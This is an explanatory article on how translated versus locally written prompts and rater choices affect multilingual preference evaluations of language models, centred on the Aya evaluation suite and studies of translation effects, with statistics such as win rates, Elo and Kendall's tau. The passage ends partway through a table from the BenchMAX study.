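# Local native-speaker raters and translated benchmarks in cross-cultural preference evaluation

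## Two ways to test a model's answers in another language

Cross-cultural preference evaluation measures which language model's answers people in a given language community prefer. A language model is the software behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Many of the standard tests for these models were first written in English, so a developer who wants to compare two models in Bengali or Estonian has to find prompts (the questions or requests users type) in that language and people to judge the answers. Developers can do each in more than one way, and their choice may affect which model ranks higher.

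An American test writer might ask, "I moved from Ohio to Texas in June. Do I have to file a state tax return this year?" Even if this is translated into flawless Bengali, hardly anyone in Kolkata will ever need the answer. A Bengali speaker in Kolkata writing a tax question might instead ask, "My employer deducted tax from my salary, but the deduction doesn't show on the tax department's website. What should I do?" A good answer to the first question depends on knowing that Texas has no state income tax, and a good answer to the second depends on knowing how Indian employers report the tax they withhold, so a model could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

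The American question is invented, but similar prompts exist. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026), which adapts a test for AI agents into other languages, describes a query about returning bottles on a road trip. Machine translation put the query into Korean but kept the US highways and imperial units. The people adapting the test then substituted Korean routes, converted the units, and moved the date to a time when South Korea had recycling rewards.

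### Who writes, who judges, who sets the criteria

In the translated design, someone writes or picks prompts in English. A machine, a person, or a machine with a human corrector then translates them into the target language, and the models answer. Raters hired centrally by the organisation that runs the evaluation judge the answers, following one set of instructions for all languages.

In the local design, native speakers write the prompts in their own language, with no English original. The raters are also native speakers, and they live in the community the prompts are about. Sometimes local people also decide what a good answer must contain.

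Each method combines three choices: who writes the prompts, who judges the answers, and who sets the criteria. An organiser can make each choice separately, and several have. For *MENLO*, a Meta project covering 47 language varieties, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) wrote prompt templates in English with blanks for the country, the nationality and a local holiday. Native speakers from each region translated the templates, filled in the blanks and graded the answers. The researchers set the grading criteria centrally, using the same four dimensions everywhere: fluency, tone, fit with local ways of speaking, and factual correctness in the local context.

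Evaluations focused on India use other combinations. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, had native speakers write the prompts and judge the answers under guidelines from the organisers. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, went further and drew their scoring criteria from interviews with Indian health organisations. Their raters used only personal preference when comparing two answers side by side. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test in which Indian experts wrote each question and its marking scheme, and a language model checks the answers against that scheme.

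If we set the criteria aside for a moment, the other two choices give four cells.

| | Centrally hired raters | Local raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Translated prompts** | The Ohio question in Bengali, judged by Bengali-speaking contractors wherever they live | The Ohio question in Bengali, judged by people in Kolkata. Close to this: Whitehouse and colleagues, who added local details to the prompts |
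| **Local prompts** | The salary question, judged by the contractors | The salary question, judged by people in Kolkata. Close to this: Watts and colleagues; Hamna and colleagues |

Centrally hired raters are often native speakers too. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), a study of how compressing a model affects its answers, human translators put English prompts into other languages, and native-level speakers who also knew English well compared the answers. A rater who grew up speaking Bengali and has lived in London for twenty years will notice a clumsy sentence as fast as anyone, but she may not be able to tell a right answer about Indian payroll tax from a plausible wrong one.

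The columns also overlap. The *MENLO* raters are in the right-hand column because they came from the relevant regions, but a single organisation recruited them and gave them one rubric, so they also fit the left-hand column.

The table mainly helps explain why two evaluations give different results. If a developer runs the top-left evaluation and then the bottom-right one, and the models swap ranks, nobody can tell why, because the prompts and the raters have both changed, and perhaps the criteria too. Measuring the effect of the prompts requires keeping the raters and the criteria fixed, and measuring the effect of the raters requires showing both groups the same answers.

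### From judgments to scores

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. In a standalone rating, a rater scores a single answer against stated criteria. Hamna and colleagues used both methods. For the standalone ratings, raters marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

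A pairwise comparison cannot show whether the winning answer was any good, since both answers may be poor. Standalone ratings can show that, but they separate the models poorly when most answers score near the top. Most of the raters Watts and colleagues consulted found pairwise comparison easier, partly because the standalone task required them to look things up online to catch invented facts. Some projects combine the two forms. The *MENLO* raters saw both answers together but gave each its own grade from 1 to 5, and the preference follows from the grades.

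The simplest summary of pairwise comparisons is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins. Say a model wins 80 comparisons out of 200, loses 60 and ties 60. Its win rate is 40% if a tie counts as no win, 55% if a tie counts as half a win, and 57% if the analyst excludes ties. Two win rates are therefore comparable only if both analysts treated ties in the same way. Ties can be common. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found that between 27% and 43% of the comparisons in each language ended in a tie, using votes from 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users chat with two models and choose a winner.

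With a dozen models, a grid of win rates becomes hard to read, and evaluators often turn to the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Every model gets a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often one model beats the other:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The expected score is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a tie. If A stands 100 points above B, the exponent is −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 is about 0.64, so A should take about 64% of the points. A 200-point gap gives 76% and a 400-point gap 91%. (The appendix to *PARIKSHA* prints the two ratings in the opposite order, which would give the stronger model the lower chance. The version above is the standard one.)

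In chess, a player's rating is updated after every game, rising if the result was better than the formula predicted and falling if it was worse, so recent games count more than old ones. This makes sense for people, whose skill changes over time, but a given version of a language model stays the same, so the order of its comparisons should not matter. Watts and colleagues therefore also computed all the ratings at once, choosing the ratings that made the observed results most probable.

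Only the differences between models' ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction. If a model is rated 1,200 in a translated evaluation and 1,100 in a local one, that is therefore no reason to think it did worse locally. Researchers compare two evaluations by looking at the gaps between models' ratings or, more often, at the models' rankings.

### How closely two rankings agree

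Kendall's tau is the usual measure of agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

Suppose a translated evaluation ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a local evaluation ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Of the ten possible pairs of models, the rankings differ on two (A and B, D and E) and match on the other eight. Tau is therefore (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6.

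Tau is easier to interpret as the share of pairs in reverse order. When there are no ties, that share is (1 − tau) / 2. In the example, it is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2, or two pairs in ten. (With ties, analysts use a variant called tau-b, and the conversion is only approximate.) Watts and colleagues treat a tau above 0.7 as strong agreement, but by this formula a tau of exactly 0.7 still leaves 15% of the pairs reversed. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared 29 models in *Gold vs. Translation*, which makes 406 pairs, so a tau of 0.7 would mean about 61 reversals.

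Tau also gives every reversal the same weight, so a swap between first and second place lowers it as much as a swap between 28th and 29th. A developer choosing a model cares mostly about the swap at the top, so Thellmann and colleagues also report how many models rank in the top five on both tests.

Agreement among raters requires a different measure, Fleiss' kappa. It compares how often several raters give the same item the same label with how often they would do so by chance, given how common each label is. It is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

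When one label dominates, a low kappa is weak evidence of real disagreement. Thellmann and colleagues asked three annotators whether each of 100 Danish questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. All three gave the same answer for 84% of the questions, but kappa was only 0.25. Nearly every answer was "yes", so two annotators would agree about 86% of the time by chance, and these annotators agreed only slightly more often, about 89% of the time.

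### How much of a reordering is chance

Before explaining why two evaluations rank models differently, researchers need to rule out chance. If raters like two models about equally, the standard error of a win rate from 200 independent comparisons is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so an observed win rate of 50% is compatible with a true one anywhere from 43% to 57%, or about 50 Elo points either way.

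If model A would win 52% of an endless series of comparisons against model B, with no ties, it will still come out behind in about 26% of samples of 200. Two separate evaluations of that size, with the same kinds of prompts and raters, would rank A and B in opposite orders more than a third of the time, even without any difference in language or culture.

Halving the interval takes four times as many comparisons, and Kreutzer and colleagues found that most public multilingual test sets for open-ended answers have fewer than 500 prompts per language. The number of prompts needed also depends on how far apart the models are. In one of their experiments, a language model judged the answers of two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to the same 500 prompts in 23 languages. A handful of prompts was enough to separate the two models in Hebrew, but 300 were too few in Chinese.

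The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but often they are only partly so. Three raters who judge the same two answers make the verdict on those answers more reliable, but they do not triple the evidence about the models, because all three verdicts come from one prompt. Watts and colleagues compared any two models on only 20 prompts per language. With 20 independent prompts, the interval for a single pair of models is about 22 points either way. Elo ratings help by drawing on each model's results against all the others, but those results still come from the same 20 prompts.

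A tau of 0.6 between a translated and a local evaluation is hard to interpret alone. A natural baseline is the tau between two runs of the same evaluation with fresh prompts. If the baseline is 0.65, switching to local prompts had very little effect, but if it is 0.95, the switch had a large effect.

### What each design is good for

The best argument for translation is that it puts the same questions in every language. If a model does worse in Galician than in Spanish on the same questions, the language is a plausible cause. If the Galician questions are different, they may simply be harder. OpenAI makes this point about its own Indian test and warns against using the scores to compare languages. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) translated an English test of truthfulness into Spanish, Basque, Catalan and Galician. The researchers considered adapting the questions to local life but decided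 against it because the versions would no longer have matched. They accepted that the test would remain mostly about the United States, and it included a literal translation of a question about eating an apple a day.

However, an identically worded question is the same task in every country only if the relevant facts are the same. *Location Not Found* (2026) describes a set of 44 questions, translated into 12 languages, whose answers depend on the country. For example, "Who was the first president?" has different answers for Spanish speakers in Mexico and Argentina, and in some countries it has no answer.

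Machine translation is also cheap. The Aya evaluation suite, which *Aya Dataset* (2024) introduced, has machine-translated prompts in 101 languages and prompts written by speakers of the language in seven. The wider field also favours translation. Of the 21 public test sets surveyed by Kreutzer and colleagues, only four were originally written in the languages they test, and two of those cover summarising and translation rather than open questions. The saving is less obvious with human translators. In the project of Hamna and colleagues, workers earned 10 rupees for each query, whether they wrote it from scratch or adapted an English one, and 20 rupees for each evaluation of an answer. Recruitment and training cost extra, but at those rates evaluating an answer costs more than writing or adapting a query.

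The argument for local prompts is that they reflect the questions people there ask. In one Kannada query from the same project, someone with dengue has heard that eating papaya leaves helps and asks if that is true. A translated list of American health questions would probably not include this. A developer who plans to offer a chatbot in Karnataka has good reason to care more about how a model answers that question than about how its performance in Kannada compares with its performance in French.

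Local prompts also avoid translationese, the unnatural wording that results when the original's grammar, sentence structure and word choice carry over into an otherwise accurate translation. It occurs in both human and machine translations. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend original prompts over translated ones partly for this reason. They note that in machine translation research, test sets made from translated text turned out to be easier than natural text and contributed to false claims that machines had matched human translators. Wording prompts naturally takes extra work. For *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers translated their instructions with Google Translate and checked them by translating them back. For German and Spanish, they then asked native speakers to memorise the task rather than its wording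 and describe it in their own words.

Even local prompts are not always questions that people really had. In the Indian health project, the workers wrote the local queries on request, as things they might ask a doctor or pharmacist. The English queries they adapted came from the logs of chatbots in use.

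## The Aya evaluation suite and its two kinds of prompt

The Aya evaluation suite contains both translated and local prompts, so a researcher could rank the same models on each kind and see whether the order changes. Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published the suite in February 2024 together with a language model, also called Aya. The team evaluated its model mainly on the translated prompts. It reported two comparisons on the local prompts, both judged by a language model, but did not report the same comparisons on the translated ones.

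### A volunteer project

On the Aya project's website, volunteers wrote prompts and answers in languages they spoke fluently, corrected examples from older collections, and rated one another's work. *Aya Dataset* reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries signed up and produced about 204,000 prompts with answers in 65 languages. They also voted on examples from several sources and approved about 81% of those that volunteers had written from scratch, the highest share for any source.

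The volunteers earned points on a leaderboard but no pay. The organisers asked for examples that represented the writer's language, culture, literature, history and region. The Telugu group, for instance, submitted as many poems as it could find in a traditional form called the Sathakam. Coverage depended on who could take part. A group of 35 Burmese volunteers started strongly but stopped when civil war broke out. About 68% of the registered users were men, and more than two-thirds were between 18 and 35.

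For the local part of the test, the team chose seven languages that each had at least 2,000 examples written from scratch and that differed in script, language family and amount of available data. It drew 250 examples at random from each. Random sampling preserves the mix of what people chose to write but does not ensure that a prompt has any local content. One English sample on Hugging Face's *Aya Evaluation Suite* page is a question about the date of Star Wars Day. Volunteers had to be fluent in a language but could live anywhere, so a Telugu prompt might have been written in Toronto.

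### Two hundred prompts without local facts

The translated prompts come from Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 English prompts and answers that employees of the American software company Databricks wrote in 2023. The Aya team sampled 500 prompts across Dolly's task types, such as brainstorming, summarising and open questions. Two reviewers rejected any that depended on geography or a particular culture, and a third settled disagreements.

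The reviewers rejected questions about which coast certain Australian cities are on and why the NFL's game is called football when the players mostly use their hands. They kept "Is art useless?" and a request for a paragraph on why nobody should keep both a cat and a bird. They also kept a question about when Denmark created a ministerial post, because the prompt included a text with the answer. The final set has 200 prompts.

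The team translated these into 101 languages with NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), Meta's machine translation model. Some of the translations were meaningless. One prompt asks, "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary". The bleak is a small European fish, but the Spanish translation offered a choice between "discouraged" and "tired". The team therefore hired professional annotators to correct the translations in six languages. The corrected Spanish question offers the fish's real name, *alburno*, or "tired". This is accurate but much easier than the English question, where both words look like descriptions of a mood.

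| Part of the suite | Who wrote the prompts | Languages | Prompts per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Aya volunteers, in their own languages | Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese, Telugu, Turkish, Yoruba | 250 |
| Machine-translated | Databricks employees, in English | 101 | 200 |
| Corrected translations | Databricks employees, in English | Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian, Spanish | 200 |

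The team left out culture and geography because it wanted to measure how fluent and how good a model's answers were in many languages. A question about the NFL would have tested knowledge of American sport in all 101 languages.

The filter also removed most of what a local evaluation is meant to test. It would have excluded both the Ohio tax question and the Kolkata one. A model that knows nothing about Indian payroll tax, or that assumes every user lives in the United States, loses little on the remaining prompts. Raters also need little local knowledge to judge the answers, so it matters less where they live. Local taste can still matter, since people in Cairo and Paris may well prefer different answers to "Is art useless?"

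The filter also makes it harder to measure the effect of translation with the suite. The local and translated prompts differ in authors, tasks and cultural content, so if two models ranked in a different order on the two sets, translation would be only one possible cause. English offers a partial check because it has prompts from both sources and neither set was translated, so translation couldn't explain a change in order there. Arabic is the only language with both local prompts and corrected translations.

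### How people judged the Aya model

The Aya model covers 101 languages and has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) compared it with mT0, which covers 46 languages, and with mT0x, a version of mT0 they had trained to cover the same 101. All three models are long out of date, and their scores now matter only as a record of how the evaluation worked.

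Paid professional annotators compared the answers in seven languages. They used the original Dolly prompts for English and the corrected translations for the other six, with 200 prompts in each language.

The raters were centrally hired annotators who already worked for Cohere, which paid them 30 Canadian dollars an hour. They self-reported native or professional proficiency in the language. Cohere tried to recruit people from the communities concerned but did not require it. Three or four annotators worked on each task, and only one judged each pair of answers.

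Annotators were to check first whether an answer did what the prompt asked, and did it accurately. They were then to consider grammar, then whether the text made sense, and last creativity, where personal preference could play a part. They could mark both answers as good or both as bad only if they could not decide. They could also report a prompt as incomprehensible.

The table gives Aya's wins as a share of all comparisons, including ties. It also shows how often GPT-4, an OpenAI model that judged the same answers, agreed with the annotator. The team left Russian and Serbian out of the mT0 comparison because mT0 was not trained on them.

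| Language | Aya's win rate against mT0 | GPT-4 agreed | Aya's win rate against mT0x | GPT-4 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 78.5% | 76.5% | 73.5% | 71.0% |
| English | 77.5% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| French | 91.0% | 82.5% | 72.0% | 71.5% |
| Hindi | 66.0% | 70.3% | 79.5% | 78.9% |
| Russian | – | – | 66.0% | 69.0% |
| Serbian | – | – | 75.5% | 78.0% |
| Spanish | 71.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
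| Average | 76.8% | 76.2% | 76.7% | 77.3% |

Aya won clearly in every language. With 200 prompts, chance can move a win rate by six or seven points either way, and the lowest figure here is 66%. (The summary figures in the paper range from 75% to 80%, depending on the passage. The averages above come from the results by language.)

But the comparison was lopsided. The answers from mT0 averaged 49 characters, against 310 for Aya, and both rival models sometimes replied in the wrong language. The annotators also faulted Aya for repeating itself, drifting off the subject and making grammar mistakes, especially in Russian and Serbian. One Arabic answer read like a literal translation from English. Aya also inserted stray phrases in numbered lists, so the first item of a Spanish list might begin "El trabajo." ("The work."). The annotators still mostly preferred Aya because its answers were fuller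 and less nonsensical, which a Hindi speaker in Toronto can judge about as well as one in Delhi.

Aya may also have benefited from the choice of prompts, because its training data included other Dolly prompts that NLLB had translated. The team kept the 200 test prompts out of training, but these also came from Dolly, and the corrected versions began as NLLB translations.

### How far the raters agreed

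To see how much the verdicts depended on the individual rater, the team had annotators judge 100 prompts a second time in each of five comparisons. The verdicts matched on 67% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.38. Like Fleiss' kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, but it compares only two sets of ratings.

The largest shift was in French, where Aya's win rate against mT0x fell from 72% in the first round to 58% in the second. The first figure covers all 200 prompts and the second only 100, so the change in prompts may explain part of the drop. But many differences between languages in the table are no bigger than this drop, so the table doesn't reliably show in which languages Aya was strongest.

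In the same languages, GPT-4 gave Aya a win rate of 88% against mT0 and 87% against mT0x, about ten points higher than the human annotators did. Ties account for the gap. The annotators called 15% of the pairs a tie, often because both answers were wrong, while GPT-4 did so for only 3%. Excluding ties, Aya won about 90% of the comparisons with either judge.

On individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 76% or 77% of the time. (The text of the paper gives 70.4% for mT0x, which does not match the results by language.) But the annotators picked Aya in 77% of the pairs, so a judge that always picked Aya would have agreed with them about as often.

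Annotators and GPT-4 agreed less often when the models were more evenly matched. The team also compared Aya with Aya Safe, a version it had trained to refuse harmful requests. On average, annotators preferred Aya in 36% of the pairs and Aya Safe in 28%, and called 36% ties. GPT-4 preferred Aya in 50% and Aya Safe in 38%, and called 12% ties. The annotators and GPT-4 gave the same verdict on only about 55% of the pairs. Excluding ties, Aya won 56% of the pairs with the annotators and 57% with GPT-4, so they agreed much more closely on the overall result than on individual pairs.

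### Two comparisons on the local prompts

Üstün and colleagues compared Aya with Bactrian-X, a model for 52 languages, on the volunteers' local prompts in Arabic, Chinese, English, Telugu and Turkish. Testing on the translated Dolly prompts would have been unfair because Bactrian-X's developers had trained it on translations of all of them. GPT-4 was the only judge. The team left out Portuguese and Yoruba because it had no published figures for GPT-4's performance in those languages.

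Bactrian-X won 60% of the English comparisons, but Aya won an average of 82% in the other four languages. It is unknown whether the ranking also depended on the kind of prompt, because there is no result on translated prompts. Aya may have had an advantage here too, since its training data included nearly 200,000 examples from the same volunteer project.

The other comparison was between a version of Aya trained on more translated text and one trained on more examples built from templates, which are fixed patterns for turning older datasets into prompts. On the local prompts in the same five languages, GPT-4 picked the translation-heavy version in 47% of pairs and the template-heavy version in 31%. Partly for this reason, the team chose the translation-heavy version as the final Aya model.

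On a group of standard multiple-choice tests, the order was reversed, with the template-heavy version scoring 75.1% and the translation-heavy version 73.9%. This reversal does not isolate the effect of local prompts, because choosing an option and writing a free answer are different tasks.

The team reported no human judgments of answers to the local prompts, though it could have collected some in Arabic and English, which its annotators already covered.

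### Which prompts later researchers used

In May 2024 Cohere For AI replaced Aya with two models that cover 23 languages. *Aya 23* (Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues, 2024) tested them using only the Dolly prompts, in the corrected version where one existed and in machine translation elsewhere. Human annotators judged the answers in English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, following the same instructions as before.

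The smaller of the new models, with 8 billion parameters, beat the original Aya in 51% of comparisons and lost in 36%. The larger, with 35 billion, won 58% and lost 31%. In English, the smaller model was about even with the original, at 43% to 44%.

GPT-4 favored the new smaller model much more strongly than the annotators did. In English, it preferred the new model in 82% of comparisons and the old one in about 11%. Ties do not explain the difference this time, because with ties excluded, the new model won 59% of comparisons with the annotators across five languages and 85% with GPT-4 across ten. The annotators had judged unfinished versions of the new models, because human evaluation takes time, and the team expected the finished ones to do better. That could explain some of the gap, but nobody repeated the human evaluation to find out how much. GPT-4 was the only judge for the comparisons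 with Google's Gemma and two Mistral models.

Two months later, in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) trained the smaller Aya 23 model further on pairs of better and worse answers. They tested the result in all 23 languages on the same Dolly prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and no human raters. Their best version won 54% of its comparisons with the model they started from and 70% of those with Gemma.

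They justified using a model judge partly by citing the original Aya evaluation as evidence that a model judge's win rates track human ones in many languages. That evaluation is weak support for a result of 54%, because its high agreement came from comparisons that Aya won easily, and GPT-4 matched the annotators far less often when the models were close. The training prompts in this study were also NLLB translations from English, so the model was trained on the same kind of text it was tested on.

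The translated prompts were convenient. They existed in all 23 languages, while the local ones existed in only five. The questions were the same in every language, so researchers could average the results. New scores were also easier to compare with old ones, and a judge needed little local knowledge. However, apart from English, only five of the 23 languages had corrected translations. The other 17 had uncorrected machine translations. *Aya Dataset* had advised researchers to report results on the machine-translated prompts alongside results on either the corrected prompts or the local ones, so researchers could follow the advice without using any local prompts.

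In 2025, Kreutzer and colleagues, a team from Cohere and Google, reused the local prompts, translating them into another language and back to see how this affected win rates. For their experiment on sample size, they used m-ArenaHard, another set of prompts machine-translated from English.

Outside users have not always distinguished between the suite's parts. For example, *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (2025), a study of nine languages, describes the Aya prompts as culturally grounded. That description fits the volunteers' prompts, but the suite's Hindi and Russian prompts are all translations from Dolly, after reviewers had removed the prompts that depended on a particular culture. The researchers translated the Hindi prompts into Punjabi, so the Punjabi text had been translated twice from the original English.

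The suite was still in use in October 2026. *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (2026), an entry in a research competition, tested a model in 27 of the suite's languages. The local prompts cover only seven languages, so the tests in at least 20 of the 27 must have used translated prompts. The researchers scored each answer automatically by how closely its wording and meaning matched a reference answer, and did not ask anyone which answer they preferred.

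## What translation does to a prompt

The two halves of the Aya suite contain different questions, so Kreutzer and colleagues tested the effect of translation on the local prompts alone. They translated each prompt into another language and back, which gave them two versions in the same language, one in a native speaker's wording and one in a translator's. The two versions mean the same thing unless the translator made a mistake.

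### There and back again

The team used 250 prompts in each of five languages. They translated the English prompts into Portuguese and back, and the others into English and back, using four systems: Google Translate, NLLB, and two general-purpose Cohere models, Aya Expanse 32B and Command A. Two small models, Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, then answered both the original and back-translated prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the better answer, and no human raters took part.

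The table shows Aya's win rate minus Gemma's, in percentage points. A minus sign means that Gemma won more often.

| Language | Original prompts | NLLB | Google Translate | Aya Expanse 32B | Command A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 71 | 68 | 58 | 84 | 74 |
| Chinese | −21 | 16 | −19 | 20 | −8 |
| English | 1 | −5 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| Portuguese | 8 | 9 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Turkish | 29 | 43 | 42 | 40 | 42 |
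| Average | 18 | 26 | 20 | 32 | 23 |

On average, translating the prompts widened Aya's lead over Gemma from 18 points to between 20 and 32. In Chinese, Gemma won by 21 points on the original prompts but lost by 16 points on the NLLB translations and by 20 on the Aya Expanse 32B translations.

The paper marks Gemma's 21-point lead as not statistically significant, which is hard to accept because, with 250 independent prompts, the 95% interval on such a gap is at most about 12 points either way. The paper marks every Gemma lead as not significant but counts a 13-point Aya lead as significant, so it may have used a one-sided test that could detect only wins by Aya.

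The Chinese reversal is also consistent with differences in translation quality. The team scored each round trip with xCOMET, an automatic measure of how well a translation matches a reference text, here the original prompt. In Chinese, the result reversed with the two lowest-scoring systems, NLLB (82 out of 100) and Aya Expanse 32B (85), while Gemma stayed ahead with Command A (88) and Google Translate (89).

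Turkish shows no such pattern. Aya's lead grew by 11 to 14 points with all four translators, though Google's Turkish translation scored 97. Either Turkish results are sensitive to very small changes in wording, or Aya did unusually badly on the original prompts by chance. The four shifts can't rule out chance because they are all measured against the same original result. A second run on the original prompts would have helped to test this.

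It is also unclear why translation tended to favour Aya. The researchers suggest that Aya Expanse 8B handles translated text better because it saw more of it in training. But the largest average shift, 14 points, came from translations by Aya Expanse 32B, a bigger model from the same family, and its phrasing may simply have suited the 8B model. NLLB's translations were slightly worse on average and moved the gap by only 8 points.

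These shifts may not be the same size in ordinary translated tests, because a round trip can introduce errors twice, while translating a test from English can do so only once. Other settings can matter at least as much. In a separate comparison of Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the team changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and Aya went from 15 points behind to 19 points ahead in Portuguese.

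### How wording moves a score

A translation error or an odd phrase can change a prompt's apparent meaning. Some models still respond to the intended meaning, while others respond to the literal translation. The first group then gains on the second, which can change the ranking.

MGSM is a set of 250 school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the Girl Scouts, but the translator dropped the "not" from the German version, which asks, "Wie viele Mädchen sind bei den Pfadfinderinnen?" ("How many girls are in the Girl Scouts?"). The answer key therefore counts a correct answer to the German question as wrong.

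*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) reports this error and many others. In another German problem, the translator changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models still gave the expected answer because they could infer the right day from the context.

Neither kind of error changes a ranking much unless some models can work out the intended meaning and others can't. When the team corrected the German questions, the scores of all 11 models rose by similar amounts, between 12 and 17 questions out of 250, though part of the gain came from rewording 22 English originals that were wrong or unclear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by one question before the corrections and Gemini 2.5 Pro led by one afterwards, which is no real change.

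Some models are more sensitive to the language of a prompt than others. *IFMTBench* (2026) gave models the same translation tasks with the instructions written in seven languages. Instruction-following varied by about 27% between the best and worst languages for Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, but by only about 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A poor translation is therefore more likely to distort a comparison between a small model and a large one than between two strong ones.

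Kreutzer and colleagues also measured how closely each model's answers followed the quality of the translated prompt. The correlation averaged 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 8B. Aya's correlation (0.25) was only slightly lower than Gemma's (0.29), so it only weakly supports the idea that Aya handles bad translations better.

The same translation error can help a model in a preference test and hurt it on a benchmark, because preference tests have no answer key. A rater who sees only the German question about the Girl Scouts will prefer the model that counted the girls in the Scouts, but the model that guessed that a "not" was missing would score higher against the benchmark's answer key.

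### Machine translation against human translation

In *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025) used the translation model NLLB to translate four English tests into 198 languages. In the tests, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, which of two events is the more likely cause or effect, and which of two endings fits a short story. Each test already had professional translations in 6 to 14 languages, so the team could give models both the professional and machine translations.

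The scores were usually close. The paper reports an average difference of under 1.5 points in one place and about 2.6% in another, while its results by language give an average of about 2 points. On the test of whether one sentence follows from another, the original Aya model scored within a point of its human-translation result in all 14 languages.

The short stories were less reliable. With machine translation instead of human translation, Aya's score dropped from 94% to 86% in Burmese, from 83% to 75% in Basque and from 90% to 82% in Russian. The score of XLM-R, an older model, barely changed, so in Russian Aya was six points ahead of it on the human translation and three points behind on the machine translation. The ranking also reversed in Basque.

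The researchers did not intend this comparison, since they trained XLM-R on each task before testing it but only prompted Aya. A fairer comparison is between Aya and BLOOMZ, which were tested in the same way. Their ranking never reversed, though a tie on the Indonesian stories became a three-point lead for BLOOMZ.

The study ranks languages by how well a model does in them, and reports high correlations between the rankings from human and machine translations. If a model does better in Spanish than in Swahili on human translations, it usually does so on machine translations too. These correlations don't show whether two models would rank in the same order on both kinds of Swahili translation, which a developer choosing between them needs to know.

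Only 25 of the 198 languages had a human translation to compare with. These include Quechua and Haitian Creole, but most are widely used, and NLLB generally translates less well into languages with little text online. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether machine translation is safe for the other 173.

Automatically removing badly translated items did not reliably help. The team had a language model mark translation errors and dropped every item with more than two serious ones. The difference between Aya's scores on human and machine translations shrank in 12 of 35 comparisons, grew in four and stayed the same in 19, some of which had no difference to remove. The difference more than doubled on the Basque stories.

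These tests may also hide some effects of translation, since a model only has to pick an option. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, trained models on either native or translated examples. The two sets of models scored differently on tests written in the target language and on tests with free-form answers, but not on other kinds.

Newer translation systems can cause the opposite problem, a test that is too easy. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 recent models questions from two tests in English, in an existing human translation and in a new translation by a language model. The models scored higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and 12 of the differences were larger than chance would explain. On a reading test, average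 accuracy was 98.8% in English, 97.7% on the language model's translation and 94.1% on the human one. In Tamil, scores were 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with the language model's.

The researchers think a language model's translation stays closer to the English, which makes it easier for models than text a person wrote or translated. If so, a higher score doesn't prove that a translation is better. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes an automated translation method and counts a model's higher scores on the new versions as further evidence of quality, but keeping more of the English phrasing could also raise scores.

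Mistakes in the human translations may explain some of the difference. Experts fluent in both languages are supposed to have translated the reading test, Belebele, without machine translation. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) found an Icelandic item whose answer options were all places except the correct one, "kalkúnn", which means turkey the bird. The Icelandic name for the country is "Tyrkland". They suspect that the translators used machine translation for at least part of the work.

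Even a sound translation can give misleading scores if the marking is careless. On the French version of MGSM, GPT-5 scored 80%, against 97.6% in English. Peter and colleagues closed ten points of the gap by changing the marking script to accept French number formats, in which 2.000 means two thousand. After they also corrected the questions, French was only 1.2 points behind.

### Does human correction solve the problem?

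The usual defence of translated tests is that native speakers can correct them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) check this most directly in *BenchMAX*. They machine-translated English tests into 16 languages, had three native speakers edit nearly every item, and used a language model to choose among the edited versions. They also gave two models uncorrected translations of four of the tests. Each cell gives Llama 3.1 70B's score first and Qwen2.5 72B's second.

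| Task | Google Translate, uncorrected | GPT-4o-mini, uncorrected | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 66.9 / 71.5 | 53.5 / 57.2 | 76.2 / 80.8 |
| Completing code | 47.8 / 50.4 | 68.2 / 75.5 | 69.7 / 78.6 |
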